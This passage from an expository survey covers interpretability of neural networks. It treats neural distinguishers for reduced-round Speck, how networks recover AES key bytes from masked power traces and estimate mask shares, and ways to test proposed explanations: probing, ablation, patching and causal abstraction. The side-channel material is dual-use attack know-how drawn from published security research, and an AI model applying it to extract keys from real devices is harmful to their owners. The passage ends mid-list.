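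To recover a key, Gohr guessed the last round keys, undid those rounds and used the network's score to judge the guess. Benamira and colleagues report that his attack on 11 rounds takes about 2³⁸ operations, compared with 2⁴⁶ for the best earlier one. In the comparison compiled by Bao and colleagues, later attacks that use networks reach 14 rounds with about 2⁶⁰ operations, and classical attacks reach 15 rounds with about 2⁶². Trying every key takes 2⁶⁴.

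The network covers only about eight of these rounds. The attacker covers the rest with a conventional differential path at the start and key guesses at the end. Bao and colleagues' related-key attack on 14 rounds has a complexity of about 2³⁶, but it requires encryptions under two keys with a chosen difference between them and works for only about one key in four million.

Gohr's network beats guessing by 43 percentage points at five rounds, 29 at six, 12 at seven and 1.4 at eight. None of these attacks comes near the full 22 rounds, and success on the reduced versions is not evidence that a network could distinguish the full cipher from random data.

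## How networks combine the shares of a masked secret

Even if a cipher withstands every attack on its output, the chip that runs it can still leak the key. An attacker who records a trace from the chip can look for values from the first round, when the cipher has just begun to mix in the key.

The usual target is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which works on bytes. In the first round, the chip XORs each plaintext byte p with a key byte k and passes the result through the S-box, a fixed table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. An attacker who knows p can compute the S-box output for every possible k. If a network can estimate the true output from a trace, even roughly, the attacker can score all 256 candidates for k on several traces and add up the scores. The correct key byte should get the highest total, and the same procedure yields the other key bytes.

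To train the network, the attacker uses a copy of the chip and sets its key. The label for each training trace is the S-box output determined by the plaintext and key.

Masking makes the task much harder. The chip handles two shares, a random byte r and S-box(p XOR k) XOR r, but never the S-box output itself. The attacker does not know r, even for the training traces, so the labels give only the XOR of the two shares. The network has to find two relevant places in a trace thousands of values long, estimate a share from each and combine the estimates.

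### Why no single moment gives the secret away

Analysts often assume that a chip's power use rises with the number of ones in the byte it is handling. Under this assumption, if the shares are a and b, the trace contains noisy readings of their Hamming weights, HW(a) and HW(b). Each share on its own is uniformly random, so the average power at each moment is the same for every secret. No single point in the trace correlates with the label, just as no single bit correlates with a parity. Training begins with a plateau similar to the one seen with parity.

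Careless programming can undo this protection. If the chip overwrites a with b in the same register (a small storage cell in the processor), its power use may depend on how many bits flip. That number is HW(a XOR b), the Hamming weight of the secret, so one moment in the trace is enough to reveal it. A designer can fix this leak by using separate registers, but an attack that combines two moments requires a different remedy, such as more noise or more shares.

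Laboratories that certify chips therefore need to know both whether a network can extract a key and how it does so. Lei and Wressnegger (2025) point out that each moment in a trace corresponds to particular instructions, so an analyst can in principle find the source of a leak. They add that this is especially difficult when the attack uses machine learning.

### Perceived information

Accuracy is a poor measure of success on noisy traces. If the labels are Hamming weights, a network that always answers 4 is right for 70 of the 256 bytes, or 27% of the time, without using the trace at all. Researchers instead use perceived information (PI), which measures how many bits of information about the label the network's probabilities supply on average:

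PI = H + average of log₂ q

Here H is the entropy of the label, meaning the uncertainty about it before anyone sees the trace, and q is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A uniformly random byte has an entropy of 8 bits. A network that gives every byte a probability of 1/256 has a PI of 8 − 8 = 0, and one that always gives the correct byte a probability of 1/64 has a PI of 8 − 6 = 2. PI is negative if the network is confidently wrong. For example, if it always gives the correct byte a probability of 1/1,024, PI is 8 − 10 = −2. The Hamming weight of a random byte has an entropy of 2.54 bits, because the middle weights are common and the extreme ones are rare.

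PI is a lower bound on the information the trace contains about the label. The usual training loss is the average of −log q, so lowering it raises PI. A sudden rise in PI on test traces shows that the network has learned something that applies to new data.

### Analysing a network without knowing the shares

Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) used these sudden rises to work out what networks learn from masked traces. They first published the work as *It's Not Just a Phase*, and the figures here come from that version. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, published a revised version later in 2025 as *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*.

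The analysis starts from a network that has already recovered a key byte, so the analyst knows the S-box output for every trace but not the shares. This rules out ordinary activation patching, because the analyst cannot pick out a trace in which one of the shares is zero.

Earlier work avoided this problem by using known shares. In *I Know What Your Layers Did*, first circulated in 2022, Perin, Karayalcin and colleagues (2026) used perceived information to measure how much each layer's activations reveal about the masks. They also fixed one share at zero inside the network and checked that the output then depended directly on the other. Both steps require a record of the chip's random numbers, which evaluators often lack.

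Other researchers designed networks that are easier to interpret, such as ones whose calculations can be converted into logical formulas. *Neural Leakage Model* (Yap, Bhasin and Zhang, 2025) also proposes an architecture meant to be interpretable. Such an architecture can help an evaluator describe how a chip leaks, but it does not explain how an ordinary network attacks the same chip. *Black Box to Blueprint* (Hajra and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) instead visualises how leakage propagates through a transformer trained on traces.

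The method of Karayalçin and colleagues works on standard networks and has four steps:

1. Track PI during training and find the epochs (passes through the training data) at which it jumps.
2. Just after each jump, compare the average logits for traces with different labels to see which labels the network can now tell apart.
3. Plot the first few principal components of a hidden layer's activations and colour each trace according to the distinction found in step 2.
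4. If the plot suggests that certain directions represent the shares, fix one of them at a chosen value and check whether the output now depends on the other share.

They applied it to three public datasets:

| | CHES_CTF | ESHARD | ASCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | ARM Cortex-M4 | ARM Cortex-M4 | 8-bit AVR |
| Type of trace | Power | Electromagnetic | Electromagnetic |
| Training traces | 30,000 | 90,000 | 200,000 |
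| Hidden layers | 4 layers of 40 units | 4 layers of 40 units | 6 layers of 100 units |
| Training epochs | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Label | Hamming weight of the S-box output | Hamming weight of the S-box output | S-box output |

Each dataset has another 10,000 traces for testing. All the networks are ordinary multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The CHES_CTF network receives 15,000 values per trace and the ASCAD network 2,000, but only a few of these values relate to the shares.

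### High and low weights on CHES_CTF

On CHES_CTF, PI rose between epochs 15 and 40, levelled off, and rose again between epochs 70 and 85. After that it hardly changed.

At epoch 50, between the two jumps, the logits separated secrets with high Hamming weights from those with low ones. Karayalçin and colleagues plotted two principal components of the first hidden layer. Traces with high-weight secrets lay along one diagonal and those with low-weight secrets along the other. The plot shows only low and high weights because they left out secrets of weight 3, 4 and 5, which make up 71% of all byte values.

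Two crossing diagonals are what we would expect if one direction in the plot represents HW(a) and the other HW(b). A position contributes to HW(a XOR b) when exactly one of the two bits is 1. For random bytes with given Hamming weights, the average number of such positions is

HW(a)(8 − HW(b))/8 + HW(b)(8 − HW(a))/8,

which simplifies to

4 − (HW(a) − 4)(HW(b) − 4)/4.

This gives the following average Hamming weights for the secret:

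| | HW(b) = 0 | HW(b) = 2 | HW(b) = 4 | HW(b) = 6 | HW(b) = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HW(a) = 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| HW(a) = 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| HW(a) = 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| HW(a) = 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| HW(a) = 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Low values lie along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and high values lie along the other diagonal. The network can separate high from low just by determining whether the two shares are on the same side of 4. Karayalçin and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting how often each pair of share weights produces each secret weight.

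### Even and odd weights

After the second jump, at epoch 100, the logits also separated even Hamming weights from odd ones. Plotted on the same two components, secrets with even and odd weights formed an alternating grid, with about nine changes across it. A byte has nine possible Hamming weights, so this again suggests that the two components represent the weights of the shares.

The alternation follows from an identity. At each position, adding the two bits as ordinary numbers gives their XOR, plus 2 if both are 1. Adding up all the positions gives

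HW(a) + HW(b) = HW(a XOR b) + 2 HW(a AND b).

The last term is always even, so

HW(a) + HW(b) = HW(a XOR b) (mod 2).

For example, the four-bit shares 1011 and 0110 have Hamming weights 3 and 2. Their XOR is 1101, with weight 3, and their AND is 0010, with weight 1. The first identity gives 3 + 2 = 3 + 2 × 1. The sum of the shares' weights, 5, and the weight of their XOR, 3, are both odd, as the second identity requires.

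If either share's Hamming weight changes by one, the secret's Hamming weight switches between even and odd, which produces a chessboard pattern. The same parity relation holds for more than two shares, because each additional XOR preserves the parity of the total weight.

The network could therefore compute the parity of all eight secret bits without reading any single bit of either share, for example by applying the zigzag function from the small parity network to HW(a) + HW(b). The plots show that the hidden layer contains the information needed for this, but Karayalçin and colleagues do not identify which function the later layers apply.

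### Why the even-odd distinction is harder to learn

*It's Not Just a Phase* does not explain why the high-low distinction comes first. One likely reason is that noise affects the even-odd distinction much more. A rough estimate of each share's weight is enough to separate high weights from low ones, but an error of one in either weight turns even into odd or odd into even.

We can estimate the difference by supposing that the trace gives each share's Hamming weight plus a bell-shaped random error with standard deviation σ. A wave such as cos(πm) turns a reading m into an even-odd signal, which is +1 for even weights and −1 for odd ones. The random error multiplies the average of this signal by e^(−π²σ²/2), and the factors for the two shares multiply:

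| Error σ, in Hamming-weight steps | Even-odd signal left for one share | Signal left for the XOR of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.005% |

This resembles learning parity with noise, where adding equations multiplies their remaining signals. The high-low signal is much more robust to noise. Subtracting 4 from each reading and multiplying the results gives the right average at any noise level. An error of one full step makes the product only about 2.25 times as variable, so an analyst would need a little over twice as many traces to measure the signal as well as without noise.

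### Recovering one share by fixing the other

The plots show that the hidden layer represents something like the two share weights, but not that the network uses them. Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether it does by fixing one of the two components and passing the altered activations through the rest of the network.

If a is all zeros, a XOR b equals b, so the secret's Hamming weight is HW(b). If a is all ones, the XOR flips every bit of b, and the secret's weight is 8 − HW(b). So if a component represents HW(a) and the analyst fixes it at the value for weight 0, the network's answer should become HW(b). In the four-bit example, where the shares are 1011 and 0110, fixing the first share's weight at 0 should change the answer from 3, the secret's weight, to 2, the weight of 0110.

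The component has to be fixed at an extreme value. By the formula for the average weight, if HW(a) is 4, the secret's average weight is 4 whatever b is, so fixing the component at its middle value would remove the information about b from the high-low signal. Karayalçin and colleagues chose −20, near a corner of the grid, by hand because it separated the predictions best.

The network nearly always predicts 3, 4 or 5, so they could not read the share's weight directly from its most likely answer. They ranked the traces by how much higher the altered network's logits were for high weights than for low ones. Since the shares are uniformly random, 1 in 256 should have weight 0, 8 in 256 weight 1, 28 in 256 weight 2, and so on. Among 10,000 test traces, they assigned weight 0 to the lowest-ranked 39 or so, weight 1 to the next 312 or so, and weight 2 to the next 1,094 or so. They then recovered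 the other share by fixing the other component.

This ranking always produces the expected number of traces at each weight, even if the order is random, so those totals are not evidence that the recovery worked. It worked only if the order of the traces matches the actual shares.

### Finding the shares in the trace

To check the recovered weights, Karayalçin and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio at each moment in the trace. They grouped the traces by recovered weight, then divided the variance between the groups' average measurements by the variance within the groups. Suppose two equally large groups average 10 and 14 units at some moment, and the variance within each is 16. The variance between the averages is 4, so the ratio is 4/16 = 0.25. Randomly assigned weights would give a ratio close to zero at every moment.

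On CHES_CTF, both sets of recovered weights produced clear spikes. One share's spikes came early, when the chip loads the mask r and prepares for the encryption, and the other's came later, when it handles the masked S-box output. This timing also identifies which share is which, which the network's output could not do because swapping the shares leaves their XOR unchanged.

The height of the spikes is weaker evidence than their position. The network calculated the recovered weights from the trace, so they must correlate with the moments it used, even if they are poor estimates of the shares. But the spikes for the two sets of weights occur at different moments, in the order in which the chip handles the shares. A network that exploited a single register overwrite would not produce this pattern.

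On CHES_CTF, the procedure in *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* estimates each share's Hamming weight, not the share itself, although the abstract describes the work as "ultimately recovering secret masks". Even a perfectly recovered weight leaves about 50 possible bytes on average, and a weight of 4 leaves 70. The estimate is enough to locate a leak, but an attacker would need more information to recover the exact mask.

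Karayalçin and colleagues suggest using the recovered masks to attack other bytes. Chips often use the same mask for several bytes, because the S-box is nonlinear and therefore hard to mask. Once an attacker has broken one byte, the estimated mask could make the others much easier to break. This would also be a good test of the method, because the original network was trained without the other bytes' labels. If the recovered mask helped predict those labels, it would have to contain real information about r.

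### One distinction on ESHARD

On ESHARD, PI jumped only once, becoming positive at epoch 4, when the network began to separate high Hamming weights from low ones. The network never learned to tell even from odd.

Too little training is unlikely to explain the difference between the two networks. The CHES_CTF network completed its second jump after about 6,400 weight updates, while the ESHARD network, with the same design and three times as many training traces, was trained for about 22,500. Noisier readings of the share weights could explain it, since it takes much less noise to hide the even-odd signal than the high-low signal. Karayalçin and colleagues do not test this.

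The two diagonals also appeared on ESHARD, but at an angle to the principal components. Principal components are the directions of greatest variation, so if both shares cause equal variation, any rotation of the two directions captures it equally well. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore rotated the coordinates to match the expected pattern, held one coordinate fixed, and rotated the result back before passing it to the next layer.

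They compared the weights recovered this way with the actual shares and report that the distributions match closely. This comparison is more direct evidence than the spikes on CHES_CTF, because the true shares come from the chip rather than the network.

They also treat the similar patterns on CHES_CTF and ESHARD as evidence that different networks learn the same features when the physical leakage is similar. The two networks have the same design and both chips are ARM Cortex-M4s, so the similarity offers limited support for a general claim.

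### Two low bits on ASCAD

ASCAD, a standard benchmark since 2018, does not leak mainly through the Hamming weight of whole bytes, so Karayalçin and colleagues trained linear probes to read each bit of the S-box input (p XOR k) and of the S-box output from the network's activations.

PI became positive between epochs 8 and 12, as the probes for the two lowest input bits improved. It then rose slightly until epoch 25, while the probes for the two lowest output bits improved. The probes for the remaining bits reached only about 55% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

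The logits changed in the same order. At epoch 12, they depended on the two input bits. By epoch 25, they also depended on the two output bits, and the network concentrated its predictions on fewer values. The first two principal components of the second layer varied with the input bits, and the third and fourth varied with the output bits.

### How much the four bits explain

The four bits divide the 256 possible S-box outputs into 16 classes. For example, the S-box replaces 00000000 with 01100011, so 01100011 belongs to the class with input bits 00 and output bits 11. If the network uses only these four bits, it should treat all outputs in a class alike.

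To test this, Karayalçin and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the class from the final layer's activations. They then spread the probability of each class evenly over its outputs and compared these simplified predictions with the network's own:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probe on the 16 classes | 64% |
| PI of the simplified predictions | 2.47 bits |
| PI of the network's own predictions | 2.58 bits |
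| Entropy between the two sets of predictions | 0.27 bits |

A random guess among 16 classes would be right about 6% of the time, and perfect knowledge of the four bits would give a PI of about 4. The simplified predictions retain 96% of the network's PI, so the four bits account for nearly all the useful information in its answers. As a control, Karayalçin and colleagues grouped the traces by bits 2 and 3, the next two bits up. The logits for the expected outputs were much lower than when they grouped by the two lowest bits, which suggests that the network hardly uses bits 2 and 3.

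These results show what the network predicts but not how it combines the shares, because the probe reads the classes only after the network has done so.

### Why recovery was only partial

Each pair of low bits has four possible values, so two shares should form a four-by-four grid in the principal component plots, but the actual grids were three by three. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this to the physical leakage, in which two of the four values mostly overlap.

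This would happen, for example, if the chip used the same power for 01 as for 10, which have the same Hamming weight. The readings would then narrow down the XOR as follows:

| | b is 00 | b is 01 or 10 | b is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is 00 | 00 | 01 or 10 | 11 |
| a is 01 or 10 | 01 or 10 | 00 or 11 | 01 or 10 |
| a is 11 | 11 | 01 or 10 | 00 |

The same identity as before always gives the parity of the two secret bits. But their XOR is fully determined only when the shares fall in one of the four corners, which happens a quarter of the time for random shares. Otherwise, two values of the XOR remain possible.

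Patching was also harder than on the other datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues trained separate probes on the final layer for the input bits and the output bits to measure the effect on each. Fixing the components for the input shares in the second layer did not work, so they patched a similar structure they found in the first layer. For the output shares, they set the first two components to zero to suppress the input bits before changing the others.

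The patches changed the outputs, and the recovered values produced spikes where the expected shares leak, though these were significantly smaller than the spikes for the actual shares. For the output bits, the researchers expected the recovered values for each share to form four groups, but those for the mask formed two and those for the masked S-box output formed three. For the input bits, the two recovered shares did not XOR to the correct label. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the method groups the traces reasonably well, but that recovering the actual values would take more work.

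The overlap in the leakage probably explains only part of this failure. If two values were indistinguishable in every share, even perfect use of the leakage would recover each pair of secret bits only 62.5% of the time, and both pairs 39% of the time. The probe on the final layer recovered both pairs 64% of the time, so the network must distinguish at least some of the overlapping values, and the patches did not recover all the information it uses.

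### Trying the method on other networks

In *Mechanistic Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Attacks*, Sips (2025) applied the method to two other networks trained on ASCAD. The work is a bachelor thesis at Leiden University that Karayalçin co-supervised. One network was a smaller multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 20 units, and the other was a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the trace to detect local patterns. Both received 1,400 selected values from each trace, whereas the original network received 2,000 values condensed from a much wider window.

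PI rose early in training for both networks, over about 20 epochs for the perceptron and 30 for the convolutional network. Probes for the two lowest input bits reached only about 60% accuracy, lower than in the original study, and probes for most other bits stayed near 50%. One of the two lowest output bits was so hard to read that Sips left it out of the logit analysis, which reduced the number of classes from 16 to 8.

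In the convolutional network, the highest logits matched the expected outputs well, although they stood out more for four of the eight classes than for the others. The perceptron gave confident predictions mainly for the same four classes. Sips plotted the principal components of both networks and found that the groups were less distinct than in the original study. Some plots of the convolutional network showed two or three groups for the input bits, but neither network showed clear groups for the output bit.

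In the plots for the convolutional network, traces with input bits 00 and 11 tended to be close together. Sips suggests that the network may represent the two bits' parity rather than their exact values. This fits the three-by-three grid in the original study, since overlapping readings of 01 and 10 would always give the parity but usually leave two possible values.

Sips reports no patching results but suggests patching as a way to strengthen the conclusions. The thesis therefore shows which bits the activations contain, but not whether the networks use them. Sips also changed the network and the selection of trace values at the same time. Training the original network on the 1,400 selected values would show whether the weaker structure comes from the data or from the smaller networks.

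## Testing whether a proposed rule is the network's rule

An analyst with a candidate rule can test it in several ways, and each test leaves room for a particular kind of mistake. A small network makes these mistakes easy to see. Its inputs are ten bits, x₁ to x₁₀, and the label is the parity of x₂, x₅ and x₉. If s is the number of ones among those three bits, the network computes the zigzag function from earlier, here with three units:

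f(s) = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2),

which goes 0, 1, 0, 1 as s rises from 0 to 3. The network answers 1 if f is above ½ and 0 otherwise. The correct explanation is that the hidden layer counts the relevant ones and the output weights turn the count into a parity.

The table lists eight tests, roughly in order of how much they establish. For each test, it also gives a false explanation of this network that would pass.

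| Test | What success establishes | A false explanation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on held-out inputs | The rule is right on most inputs | The answer is the parity, but reversed when the other seven bits are all 1 |
| Agreement on all 1,024 inputs | The rule always gives the network's answer | The network has a separate detector for each odd pattern |
| Reading the input weights | Which bits can affect the answer | The network takes a majority vote of the three bits |
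| Probing | An analyst can read a quantity from the activations | The network uses x₇ (if an idle hidden unit copies it) |
| Ablation | The network needs a part | The first hidden unit computes the parity |
| Patching | A change to the activations has the predicted effect | The hidden layer stores the parity and not the count |
| Replacement by a formula | The formula is accurate enough for the later layers | The third hidden unit outputs 10 when all three bits are 1 |
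| Proof of accuracy | The accuracy cannot be lower than the bound | The network is a lookup table |

The order is only rough, because some tests concern the network's answers and others its inner workings.

### Comparing answers

The false rule in the top row differs from the parity only when all seven irrelevant bits are 1. The other three bits can take any values, so the two rules differ on eight inputs. A random test set of 100 inputs misses all eight about 44% of the time. Held-out accuracy therefore limits how often a rule can be wrong, but the rule can still fail on every input of a rare type. Testing every input removes this doubt when there are ten bits, but 100 bits give too many inputs to test.

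Comparing a rule's individual answers with the network's is a stricter test than comparing their accuracy, so the agreement between Gohr's network and the distinguisher rebuilt without a neural network is informative. The comparison has to involve the network, though. The residue check for LWE secrets compares a candidate secret with the data, so it can confirm the secret without testing the network.

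### Reading the weights

In the example, only x₂, x₅ and x₉ have nonzero weights into the hidden layer, so the output can depend only on those bits. But the same hidden units can compute a majority vote if the output weights are changed to 0, 1 and −1. The output is then ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), which equals 0, 0, 1, 1 for s = 0, 1, 2, 3. An analyst who traces only which inputs matter, as Hassan did for one output bit of xorshift128, therefore cannot tell parity from majority.

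Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, try to read a network's function from its weights. They sort the weights into positive, negative and zero, and look for groups of neurons that receive the same inputs. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1) is active only if both bits are 1, so it computes their AND. A trained network may spread this AND over several neurons that are also used in other calculations. Adler and colleagues found such patterns far more often than expected by chance, and used them to fully explain several small networks without recording any activations. Most of these networks had one hidden layer and computed an OR of several ANDs.

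The signs of the output weights are less informative for the parity network. Weights of 1, −1 and 1 have the same signs as the correct 1, −2 and 2, but they give f the values 0, 1, 1, 2. With the threshold at ½, the network then computes the OR of the three bits, not their parity. The analyst also needs the weights' sizes, and should check the resulting formula against the network's answers.

### Why probes mislead

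A probe may find a quantity that the network does not use. If we add a fourth hidden unit that copies x₇ and give it an output weight of zero, a probe will read x₇ from the hidden layer with perfect accuracy, although x₇ never affects the answer. Training does not force a network to discard every irrelevant input, so this can easily happen by accident.

A probe can also perform the computation it is supposed to detect. If a layer merely holds the ten input bits, a probe with three ReLU units can compute the zigzag function and output the correct parity every time, even though the layer has not combined any bits.

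Using only linear probes reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A linear rule applied to the raw bits can get six of the eight patterns of the three relevant bits right by outputting 1 when at most one of them is 1, so 75% accuracy is no evidence that the layer computes a parity. If the layer contains enough ReLU units with random weights, their nonlinearity lets a linear probe fit any labelling of the 1,024 inputs.

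One control is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained network of the same design and test both probes on fresh inputs. Higher accuracy on the trained network shows that training made the quantity easier to read. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never settled the question.

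### Ablation and patching

Ablation does test whether the network needs a part, but its result depends on what the analyst puts in the part's place. Here are two ways to remove the first hidden unit, ReLU(s), whose average value is 1.5:

| First hidden unit | f at s = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 100% |
| Set to zero | 0, 0, −2, −2 | 50% |
| Set to its average | 1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 75% |

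The unit only supplies the count, which the other two units correct. Setting the unit to zero reduces accuracy to chance because the count they correct is then missing, so the drop in accuracy does not show that this unit computes the parity.

Patching can separate these explanations if they predict different results for the patch. Copying all three hidden values from one input's run into another's makes the network give the first input's answer, whether the layer stores a count or a parity. But if we copy only the first value, from an input with s = 2 into a run with s = 0, f rises from 0 to 2 and the answer changes from 0 to 1. Both inputs have even parity, so the answer would not change if the layer stored only the parity. The experiments that recovered shares from masked chips also relied on a specific prediction, that fixing one share would make the answer follow the other.

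Replacing a component with a formula tests whether the network still gives the same answers, so it can miss errors in the formula. For example, suppose we replace the third unit with a formula that gives 10 when s = 3 and 0 otherwise. When s = 3, f rises from 1 to 19, but every answer stays the same. Comparing the formula with the unit's actual values would show that 10 is ten times too large.

### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

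In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of one network can pass the tests researchers commonly use. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, which they did in two ways.

In one search, researchers tested every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that can run alone, by removing everything outside it and running it on the XOR data. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then searched each one layer by layer for logic gates that matched the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

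In the other search, they began with two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each intermediate value. To test a match, they took the intermediate value from a run on one input and patched it into a run on another, in both the algorithm and the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same answer. They found 159 ways of matching neurons to intermediate values that scored perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

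The method partly explains why there were so many interpretations. Méloux and colleagues allowed only intermediate values of 0 and 1, but a neuron can take other values. For example, a unit that adds two bits takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes OR if the analyst groups 1 with 2, and AND if the analyst groups 0 with 1. Describing the unit as a count covers both readings. Similarly, if a unit has no effect on the answer, circuits with and without it both work. Many of the 45,500 explanations may therefore differ only slightly. They also did not have to pass the swap test.

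The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test on two different algorithms. An analyst who had tested only one algorithm would have found perfect support for it and might not have tested the other.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates.

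Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, but they could not count those in the whole network because they could not search the earlier layers exhaustively.

### Can several descriptions be right?

One reply is that two descriptions can look incompatible and still describe the same mechanism. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* using XNOR gates. XNOR is the opposite of XOR, so it outputs 1 when two bits are equal. Two XNOR gates turn four input bits into B₁ and B₂, and a third combines B₁ and B₂ into the answer C.

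A second model of the same calculation has the intermediate values D₁ and D₂. D₁ is the same as B₁, while D₂ is already the XNOR of B₁ and B₂, and C simply copies it. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the values are:

| | First intermediate value | Second intermediate value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | B₁ = 0 | B₂ = 1 | 0 |
| Second model | D₁ = 0 | D₂ = 0 | 0 |

If we change B₁ to 1 and hold B₂ fixed, the answer becomes 1, but if we change D₁ to 1 and hold D₂ fixed, the answer stays 0. The same intermediate value seems to matter in only one of the models because holding D₂ fixed while D₁ changes requires B₂ to change too, and the two changes cancel. Each model translates exactly into the other, so both give the same predictions about what the system will do.

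This reply works only for descriptions that translate into each other, not for two circuits that respond differently when the analyst changes their inputs or parts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on Méloux and colleagues' work by varying seven choices an analyst has to make, and reports that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

Méloux and colleagues consider a more practical reply, that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it. Several explanations can be acceptable by that standard. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which give identical predictions. For example, an engineer who wants to stop a network using x₅ may not care which of two accurate circuit diagrams to use.

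Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for those who want a single explanation. These could require an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify each part it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

Even if researchers agree on which algorithm a network implements, they may not know where in the network it is implemented. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one map can link the same network to the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree under interventions, this may not determine where the network represents each variable.

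### When any algorithm fits any network

The swap test comes from causal abstraction, a theory in which a network implements an algorithm if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. Early versions assigned each of the algorithm's variables to its own group of neurons. Because networks often spread a quantity over many neurons, later versions first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. This conversion, called an alignment map, must be reversible because the analyst swaps some of the coordinates between two runs and then converts the result back into activations.

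Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that this test becomes trivial if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm that solves a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. They assume that each input produces different activations in the layer, and that some setting of the activations produces each possible answer. A complicated enough map can then work like a lookup table, identifying the inputs from their activations and setting the new activations to values that produce the answer the algorithm requires.

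As an example, consider an algorithm that computes v = x₂ XOR x₇ and then outputs v XOR x₇ XOR x₅ XOR x₉. The two copies of x₇ cancel, so the answer is the parity of x₂, x₅ and x₉. If we take v from another input where x₇ is different, however, x₇ no longer cancels and affects the answer. The parity network never computes v, yet an unrestricted map could match the algorithm's answer for all million or so pairs of inputs. (The hand-built network escapes because it produces the same activations for every input with the same count. A trained network would rarely escape, because its irrelevant weights are seldom exactly zero.)

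To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained them on a network that checks whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, alignment fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer kept the two comparisons in an accessible form. This drop disappeared with non-linear maps. The most flexible maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy even on networks with random weights.

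They obtained a more extreme result with Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. Non-linear maps perfectly aligned the proposed algorithm with models that had random weights and with small trained models that cannot do the task. The perfect scores must come from the maps, since these models don't implement the algorithm.

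Requiring the map to be linear removes this problem, because a linear map cannot act as a lookup table for arbitrary inputs. In the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tested, linear alignment improved roughly as the model learned the task. But the restriction assumes that networks store the relevant quantities in linear form, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring it. The linear maps' accuracy also sometimes exceeded the model's own, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

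Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the alignment largely failed. The proof guarantees only that a suitable map exists for a given set of inputs, not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to which maps to allow.

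### False features under linear maps

A linear map can still create a causal connection that the network does not have. In the parity network, the idle fourth unit, h₄, copies x₇ and does not affect the output. A linear map could replace the four hidden values with the coordinates h₁ − h₄, h₂, h₃ and h₄. If the analyst then changes h₄ from 0 to 1 and holds the other coordinates fixed, h₁ must also rise by 1 to keep h₁ − h₄ the same. This raises f by 1 and changes an answer of 0 to 1.

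x₇ does not control the answer, because changing it in the input leaves h₁ unchanged. The patch makes it look as if x₇ does, so comparing a patch's effect with that of a real change to the input is a useful check.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls such false connections parasite features. They arise when one direction in the activations distinguishes inputs by some property, another direction controls the output, and the alignment map links the two. In one example, a language model seems to choose between "is" and "are" by the gender of the subject. One direction in its activations may distinguish "man" from "woman", and another may control the verb, without the model ever connecting them.

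Parasite features have been found in language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Passing a swap test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even with linear maps.

### Checking every step of an explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a set of axioms that compare an explanation with a network at each step. The analyst divides both into the same number of steps and supplies two translations, one from activations to the explanation's symbols and one back. Four of the axioms can be checked by measurement:

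- Component equivalence: starting from the network's own state, one step of the explanation predicts the next state.
- Prefix equivalence: the explanation, run from the original input, predicts the network's state after each step.
- Component replaceability: putting one step of the explanation into the network leaves its answer unchanged.
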